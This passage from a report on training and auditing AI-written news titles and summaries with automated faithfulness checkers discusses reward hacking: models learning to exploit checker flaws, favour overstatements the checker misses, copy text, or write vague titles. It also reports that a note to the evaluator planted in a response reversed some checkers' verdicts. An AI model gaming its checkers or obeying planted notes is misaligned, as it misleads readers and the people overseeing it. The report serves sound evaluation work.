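The copy test would be harmful because training would favor the overstated coffee title over the faithful one. The faithful title, "People over 60 who drank coffee daily had fewer falls", copies ten consecutive words from the report, so it would get no credit. The overstated causal title, "Daily coffee cut falls among people over 60", counts as authored and, with the checker's score of 0.62, would get a credit of 0.31.

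Copying is also less of a fault in a title than in a long answer. A long answer pieced together from its sources may serve readers badly, but a title that repeats the source's main finding word for word can be excellent. However, a model may copy a safe but unimportant sentence, or a finding without the qualification in the next sentence. A reward for stating the main finding would address the first problem better than a penalty for copying.

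Vagueness is probably the bigger danger. "A song was released" is about as long as a title, and many sources would support it. Pham and colleagues detect vacuous sentences by checking them against the question, but a title has no question. A developer could instead check the title against other articles on the same topic. Several reports might support "Researchers studied coffee and older people", but few would support the specific finding about falls. This test would need its own trial, since routine news events can produce many similar articles.

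Training could also teach a model to exploit checker flaws unrelated to the title's content. For example, some older checkers give text a higher score when an empty phrase such as "The document discusses" is added. An editor would quickly notice if every title began that way, but would find it much harder to notice that a model had learned which kinds of causal claim its checker tends to accept.

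The other two families of methods would provide worse rewards. A stance detector usually labels an exaggerated title "agree", so training on that label would do little to discourage exaggeration. A mismatch detector trained on mixed-up articles would mostly reward titles for being on topic.

Publishers might want to combine a checker with a reward for clicks, for instance by letting only titles that pass the check compete for readers. Suppose 10% of a model's titles are overstated, and the checker catches 67% of those and keeps 89% of the sound ones. About 4% of the titles that pass will be overstated. If readers are three times as likely to choose an overstated title as a sound one, 11% of the titles they choose will be overstated, slightly more than before the check. Training on those titles would then teach the model to write the kinds of overstatement that the checker misses.

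### Training on pairs that two checkers agree about

One way to reduce the influence of a single checker's mistakes is to use two and discard the cases on which they disagree. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, did this as follows:

1. A model writes two similar summaries of each source, for instance the two that it considers most probable.
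2. SummaC's trained version and SBERTScore, which measures how similar the summary's sentences are to the source's, each score both summaries.
3. If both checkers prefer the same summary, the pair goes into the training data. Otherwise it is left out.
4. The model learns from the remaining pairs with DPO.

Keeping only the pairs on which two checkers agree could reduce the share of wrong labels. If each checker chose the wrong summary in 20% of pairs, and their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on 32% of pairs. If those were dropped, about 6% of the remaining pairs would have the wrong label. In the experiments, the checkers disagreed on 27% to 37% of pairs. But real checkers share some mistakes, and this filter can't remove those. For example, SummaC and SBERTScore may both favor summaries that stay close to the source's wording.

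The table shows how four models' AlignScore results changed on the BBC articles. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which ChatGPT preferred the trained model to the starting model on overall quality. Ties may affect this share.

| Model | AlignScore before | AlignScore after | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 86.6 | 51.4% |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 75.8 | 44.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 86.1 | 88.7 | 42.0% |
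| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 82.5 | 83.2 | 39.0% |

The older models, BART and GPT-J, improved a lot, and the newer ones only a little. On a second dataset, of Reddit posts, all four models improved by 2 to 9 points. Discarding the disputed pairs worked better than keeping them in 11 of 16 comparisons.

These results are hard to interpret because AlignScore is closely related to SummaC. Both estimate entailment between parts of the source and each summary sentence, and both tend to favor the source's wording. Training on SummaC's preferences could therefore raise AlignScore more than it improves faithfulness. Ye and colleagues don't report human ratings or how much of the summaries' text was copied from the source, which matters because DPO increased copying in the experiments on long answers.

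ChatGPT preferred the starting model's summaries to the trained model's in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. Its explanations suggest that the trained models had left out details to avoid mistakes. The researchers consider some of those details unnecessary, and they may be right, but an automatic judge can't determine whether readers lost anything important.

Nearly identical pairs seem well suited to titles. If one title says that coffee drinkers "had fewer falls" and the other that coffee "cut falls", the model can learn from that difference alone. The checkers would still have to pick the title that the source supports.

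### Using a checker while the model writes

A developer can also use a checker to guide a model's writing without training the model, but ordinary checkers are designed to judge complete sentences. In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) trained a small checker (1 billion parameters) to judge unfinished text. It treats the beginning of a summary as supported if some sensible ending would make the whole text supported.

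Before the model adds each word or piece of a word, the checker gives each of the most likely candidates a probability of support, p. If p is below 0.5, the method adds λ ln(p / (1 − p)) to the model's score for that candidate, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1 and p = 0.1, this divides the candidate's probability by nine relative to candidates without a penalty. In the researchers' example, the penalty steers a model away from calling a former goalkeeper "Jeremy" when the article calls him "Nicky".

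For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, this raised the share of supported sentences on the BBC articles from 81.5% to 87.0% and increased the time per summary from 5.3 to 7.2 seconds. A 3-billion-parameter model reached 82.4% with the checker, slightly better than the larger model without it. An earlier method, which completes the summary for every candidate word before checking it, took 114 seconds per summary with a 1-billion-parameter model and improved faithfulness less. These faithfulness figures come from Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, and ratings by GPT-4.1 also improved.

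For titles, the method should work better on unsupported causal claims than on missing qualifiers. Once a model has written "Daily coffee cut falls", hardly any ending would make the title faithful to the report, so a good checker could penalize the word "cut" immediately. But "People who drank coffee daily had fewer falls" could still continue with "if they were over 60". The missing qualifier becomes an error only when the title ends, so a developer should also check the finished title. The checker was also much less reliable near the beginning of a sentence, which is a disadvantage for titles because they are so short.

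Harary and colleagues suggest using their checker to reward a model for each word during training, but leave this to future work. Such a reward could show the model which words made a title wrong, while the entailment reward for one-sentence summaries gave one score at the end of each summary.

A simpler approach is to write several complete summaries and pick the best. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, warn that using a single checker to pick the summary carries over that checker's biases. Their system scores 16 candidates on consistency with the source and on agreement with 64 other summaries by the same model, giving agreement three times as much weight. On the BBC articles, this raised the average score on FIZZ, a separate checker, from 16.9 to 27.8.

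Agreement among candidates should help remove a rare mistake, such as a wrong name that appears in one candidate, but it could make a habitual overstatement worse. If a model gives the coffee report a causal title in most of its attempts, the causal version will score highest on agreement.

Picking the highest-scoring answer also favors copying, even without training. When Pham and colleagues did this with eight answers from each untrained model, the copy share rose for every model and set of questions.

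## How should an audit of generated titles and summaries be run?

An audit can catch bad titles before publication or estimate how often a system writes them. Catching them requires a person to read whatever the checker flags, and many false flags are tolerable if reading the flagged titles is still much faster than reading every title. Estimating the rate requires knowing how often the checker is wrong, which can only be measured with human labels.

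### Catching bad titles before publication

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 titles, of which 50 are unsupported. A checker with a keep rate of 89% and a catch rate of 67%, like the decision models measured earlier, will flag

50 × 0.67 + 950 × 0.11 = 33.5 + 104.5 = 138 titles.

Only about 34 of these are unsupported, so roughly three flags in four are false. The checker also accepts 16 or 17 unsupported titles.

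This is still useful, because an editor who read 138 randomly chosen titles would find about seven unsupported ones instead of 34. But false flags waste time and, as Hobbs and Hinson point out, teach reviewers to ignore the checker.

The next table keeps the same checker and changes only how many titles are unsupported.

| Unsupported, of 1,000 | Flagged | Share of flags that are right | Share of accepted titles that are unsupported |
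|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 116 | 6% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 138 | 24% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 166 | 40% | 4.0% |
| 250 | 250 | 67% | 11% |
| 500 | 390 | 86% | 27% |

When the system that writes the titles makes fewer errors, a larger share of the checker's flags are false, so an editor can trust each flag less. Even a far more accurate checker would have this problem if errors were rare enough. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the example of a labeler that wrongly flags only 0.1% of acceptable posts. If only 0.1% of posts break the rules, about half of its flags are false.

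A stricter checker catches more unsupported claims, but it adds many more false flags than correct ones. In a sample that Hobbs and Hinson tested, one decision model accepted 89.5% of supported claims and caught 67.8% of unsupported ones, while a general-purpose model accepted 79.7% and caught 79.5%. On the 1,000 titles, the general-purpose model would catch about six more unsupported titles than the decision model and wrongly flag 93 more supported ones. Changing a single checker's cutoff to make it stricter involves the same kind of tradeoff.

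If the checker's probabilities are accurate, an auditor can choose a cutoff by weighing the time it takes to read a flagged title against the harm of publishing an unsupported one. For example, if reading takes two minutes and publishing an unsupported title does as much harm as losing an hour, any title with more than a 1 in 30 chance of being unsupported is worth reading. But the probabilities can be wrong. Do Rosario and Atef found that among claims to which the decision model JEV gave about a 5% chance of being supported, annotators judged 29% to be supported. An auditor therefore needs some labeled titles to choose a cutoff.

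The AI system could also rewrite flagged titles, which would spare the editor many false flags, but a person should look at the title after one or two failed attempts. If the system keeps writing overstated titles for the same article, and the checker has an independent 33% chance of missing each one, there is a 70% chance that at least one of three versions will get through.

### Estimating how often a system overstates

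An auditor can work back from the share of titles flagged (13.8% in the example) to the share that are unsupported (5%). If e is the true share of unsupported titles, k the keep rate and c the catch rate, the earlier formula for the share flagged, f, rearranges to

f = (1 − k) + e × (k + c − 1).

Solving for e gives

e = (f − (1 − k)) / (k + c − 1).

For the 1,000 titles, this gives (0.138 − 0.11) / (0.89 + 0.67 − 1) = 0.028 / 0.56 = 5%, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for AI judges.

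The formula is exact, but the rates that go into it are estimates. If the true keep rate were 89% and an auditor measured it as 87%, the formula's result would fall from 5% to 1.5%. If the auditor measured 91%, the result would rise to 8.3%. A keep rate measured on 190 supported titles can easily be off by two percentage points.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. If the checker judges n titles, and people have labeled separate samples of s supported and u unsupported ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

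[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − e)² k(1 − k)/s + e² c(1 − c)/u] / (k + c − 1)².

The table applies this to the example, assuming people label a random sample and the checker then judges 1,000 other titles. The last column shows what the auditor would get by ignoring the checker and counting the unsupported titles in the labeled sample. The margins are for 95% intervals.

| Titles labeled by people | Corrected estimate | Direct count |
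|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% ± 8.8 points | 5% ± 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 5% ± 5.2 points | 5% ± 1.4 points |
| 5,000 | 5% ± 4.1 points | 5% ± 0.6 points |

For a single audit, then, the human labels are more useful than the checker. Lee and colleagues also find that a corrected estimate beats human labels alone only under some conditions, and rare errors combined with a mediocre checker make that less likely. The correction is more useful when people label titles once and the checker then monitors new titles every month. It remains valid if the share of unsupported titles changes, as long as the keep and catch rates stay the same.

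### Error rates from the wrong kind of text

Keep and catch rates often change between kinds of text. On one-sentence news summaries, one of Hobbs and Hinson's decision models kept 76.5% of supported claims and caught 75.1% of unsupported ones. If titles were like those summaries and 5% were unsupported, the model would flag 26% of them. An auditor who corrected that figure using the model's average rates across the whole benchmark would estimate that 27% were unsupported. If the titles were instead like the benchmark's longer news summaries, where the model kept 97.4% and caught 36.8%, the same calculation would give an estimate of −12%.

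Godbole and Jia tested the correction on real data. They measured the keep and catch rates of Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on text from one AI system, then used those rates to correct its estimates for five other systems doing the same task. They also tried setting the cutoff so that the checker flagged the same share of the first system's claims as people did. The table shows the average error of the estimates, in percentage points.

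| Text | No correction | Corrected with the formula | Adjusted cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Answers to questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Descriptions of data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The formula made three of the four estimates worse. It did worst when the first system had the fewest errors, because there were too few unsupported claims to measure the catch rate, and the average error on CNN and Daily Mail summaries rose from 4.5 to 65.6 points. Adjusting the cutoff worked better because it makes missed claims and false alarms cancel out, but they will stop canceling out if a new system makes errors much more or less often.

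Reusing one system's rates is particularly risky when comparing two systems. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, summarizes a judge's quality as k + c − 1, the denominator of the correction formula. If this number halves, errors in the measured rates have about twice the effect. On biology questions, one judge's quality was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. In one of Fiedler's comparisons on real data, applying one model's rates to both made the better model look clearly worse. An auditor comparing two title-writing systems should therefore label titles from both.

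A low flag rate also doesn't prove that the titles and summaries are good. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the problem patterns in a company's automated conversations. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, but that result alone couldn't show how many problems the set contained.

Whatever method an auditor uses, the published interval should reflect the uncertainty in the checker's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a model that judged whether pairs of review comments were similar. Humans had labeled 164 pairs. The researchers recalculated the corrected estimate 10,000 times, each time resampling the papers and randomly varying the error rates to reflect the uncertainty from the small labeled sample. They reported the middle 95% of the results.

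### Using the same reading for both purposes

If editors already read every flagged title, an auditor can get a good estimate with little extra reading. The editors' readings show how many flags are right, so the only unknown is how many unsupported titles the checker accepted. In the example, reading 200 of the 862 accepted titles would turn up about four unsupported ones. Combined with the flagged titles, this would put the share of unsupported titles at about 5%, with a margin of roughly 2 points, compared with 3 points for 200 titles picked at random from all the titles. The auditor also doesn't have to assume that the checker performs as it did on some other text.

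If nobody reviews the titles the checker flags, the audit can use PPI++, a method Fiedler found more stable than the formula. PPI++ starts with the share of unsupported titles people find in a random sample, then uses the checker to adjust for a sample that has too many or too few by chance. Suppose people find that 6% of 200 random titles are unsupported, and the checker flags 16% of those 200 but only 13.8% of all titles. The sample probably had a slightly higher share of unsupported titles than the full set, so PPI++ lowers the estimate to about 5.6%. With a checker this weak, the gain is about the same as having one seventh more labels.

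In either case, the people reading the titles should record what is wrong with each one. A checker flags an overstatement and a misspelled name the same way, so a corrected flag rate can only estimate the share of titles that are unsupported for any reason.

### Sending uncertain verdicts to a stronger model

An auditor can pass doubtful titles to a more expensive model first, so that not all of them have to go to a person. In the experiment described earlier, Li, Miao and colleagues sent JEV's uncertain choices between two AI responses to GPT-6 Astra, without showing it JEV's answer. The table gives more detail. Its last row comes from a live test on two new sets of questions, with cutoffs fixed in advance.

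| Test | Sent to GPT-6 | JEV alone | Combined | GPT-6 alone | Cost, compared with GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences | 25% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
| Difficult questions | 65% | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |
| Live test | 74% | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 76% |

The method preserved GPT-6's accuracy, but it saved much less money where JEV was weak, such as on questions whose answers it had to work out. JEV was also misled more easily when the wrong answer was written more elaborately, and its confidence then predicted its mistakes less well. This is a concern for summaries because an overstated summary can be very well written.

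Li, Miao and colleagues recommend labeling about 100 local examples and choosing a cutoff for which even a pessimistic estimate of the lost accuracy stays within two points. In their simulations, cutoffs chosen this way lost more than two points of accuracy about 5% of the time, compared with about 45% for cutoffs chosen by the average result.

The evidence on checking claims against sources is less encouraging. Do Rosario and Atef sent about 30% of their 495 claims from JEV to GPT-6 Astra.

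| | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV alone | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| Combined | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |

The combination cost a third as much as GPT-6 Astra but accepted more unsupported claims. Sending a similar share at random worked about as well, partly because JEV's confidence only moderately predicted its mistakes. Given one correct and one wrong verdict, JEV's confidence was higher for the correct one 72% of the time. When the researchers chose the cutoff on the same claims they used for scoring, the result looked 1.7 points better and the cost fell to $1.62, so an auditor should test a cutoff on titles that were not used to choose it.

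### How decision models compare with language-model judges

JEV is only one decision model, and others behave quite differently. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026), the broadest comparison so far, tested 14 decision models against four language-model judges on eleven benchmarks. Five of the 14 picked the better response at a rate statistically indistinguishable from that of GPT-5.6 without reasoning. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions, the decision models scored between 66.6% and 84.6%, while GPT-5.6 with reasoning scored 93.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 94.7%.

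When the decision models also received a reference answer written by GPT-5.6, eleven of them reached 90.3% to 93.4%. This is promising for title checking, where the source plays a similar role to the reference answer. But a reference answer is short and states the relevant fact directly, while a source may be long, and the checker has to find the fact in it. On long inputs, even the strongest decision models scored 10 to 12 points below GPT-5.6. None of the benchmarks involved checking titles against articles.

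Subramanian also inserted a note to the evaluator into the wrong response. The note reversed less than 5% of correct verdicts for five decision models and between 17% and 49% for the other nine. An auditor should test the evaluator for this weakness before using it to check summaries of text from strangers, because a summary could carry over such a note from its source.

### What a second checker adds

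A second checker helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Do Rosario and Atef published enough counts to calculate how well JEV and GPT-6 Astra would perform if an auditor combined them by simple rules. The last two columns apply the resulting rates to 1,000 titles, 50 of them unsupported.

| Flag a claim when | Catch rate | Keep rate | Titles flagged | Share of flags that are right |
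|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV rejects it | 77% | 82% | 211 | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra rejects it | 86% | 73% | 296 | 15% |
| Both reject it | 75% | 86% | 172 | 22% |
| Either rejects it | 88% | 69% | 335 | 13% |

If an editor read only the titles that both models reject, they would read 39 fewer than with JEV alone and miss only one more unsupported title. If the models' mistakes had been independent, this rule would have flagged only about 79 titles, and 42% of those flags would have been correct. But both models were wrong on the same 66 claims, three times as many as expected by chance. For some of those claims, the label may be wrong and both models right.

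*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found even more overlap when models graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts. On the errors JEV was most confident about, three inexpensive language-model judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with 50% expected if errors were independent. Sending JEV's uncertain verdicts to one of these judges was at most 2.7 points more accurate than using the best single judge, with the best possible cutoff. The judges may have agreed because they all read the grading rules more strictly than the human raters did, rather than because they were careless.

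Agreement between two checkers is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, but it can still help an auditor decide what not to read. When both of GauntletScore's decision models were confident that a claim was supported, they were right 98.7% of the time. An auditor choosing a second checker should test both checkers on labeled titles and count the unsupported ones that both accept.

### Which checks to run, and what people should read

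A sensible audit starts with the errors that software can identify most reliably. A mismatch detector can find titles attached to the wrong article. A stance detector can find titles that their articles contradict, and can also flag possible rumors presented as fact, which a person should then check. A capable language model could do the work of both detectors in one request, so a publisher that already uses such a model may not need them.

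The audit should then use entailment-based checkers and decision models to find wrong numbers, added facts and missing qualifiers. For causal claims, it helps to assess the strength of the title's claim and the source's claim separately. If the source is a research paper, the checker needs the full text, not just the abstract.

Human reviewers should read the flagged titles, those on which checkers disagree, and a random sample of the rest. Reviewers are also needed for questions that depend on judgment or expertise, such as whether a study's design justifies a causal claim or whether leaving out a caution would mislead the intended readers.

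Human readers will disagree about some titles, so at least two people should label each title in the sample independently, using written rules with examples. If both reject 4% of the titles and only one rejects another 3%, the audit should report a range of 4% to 7%. Settling every dispute by majority vote would hide how much the result depends on how strict the readers are.
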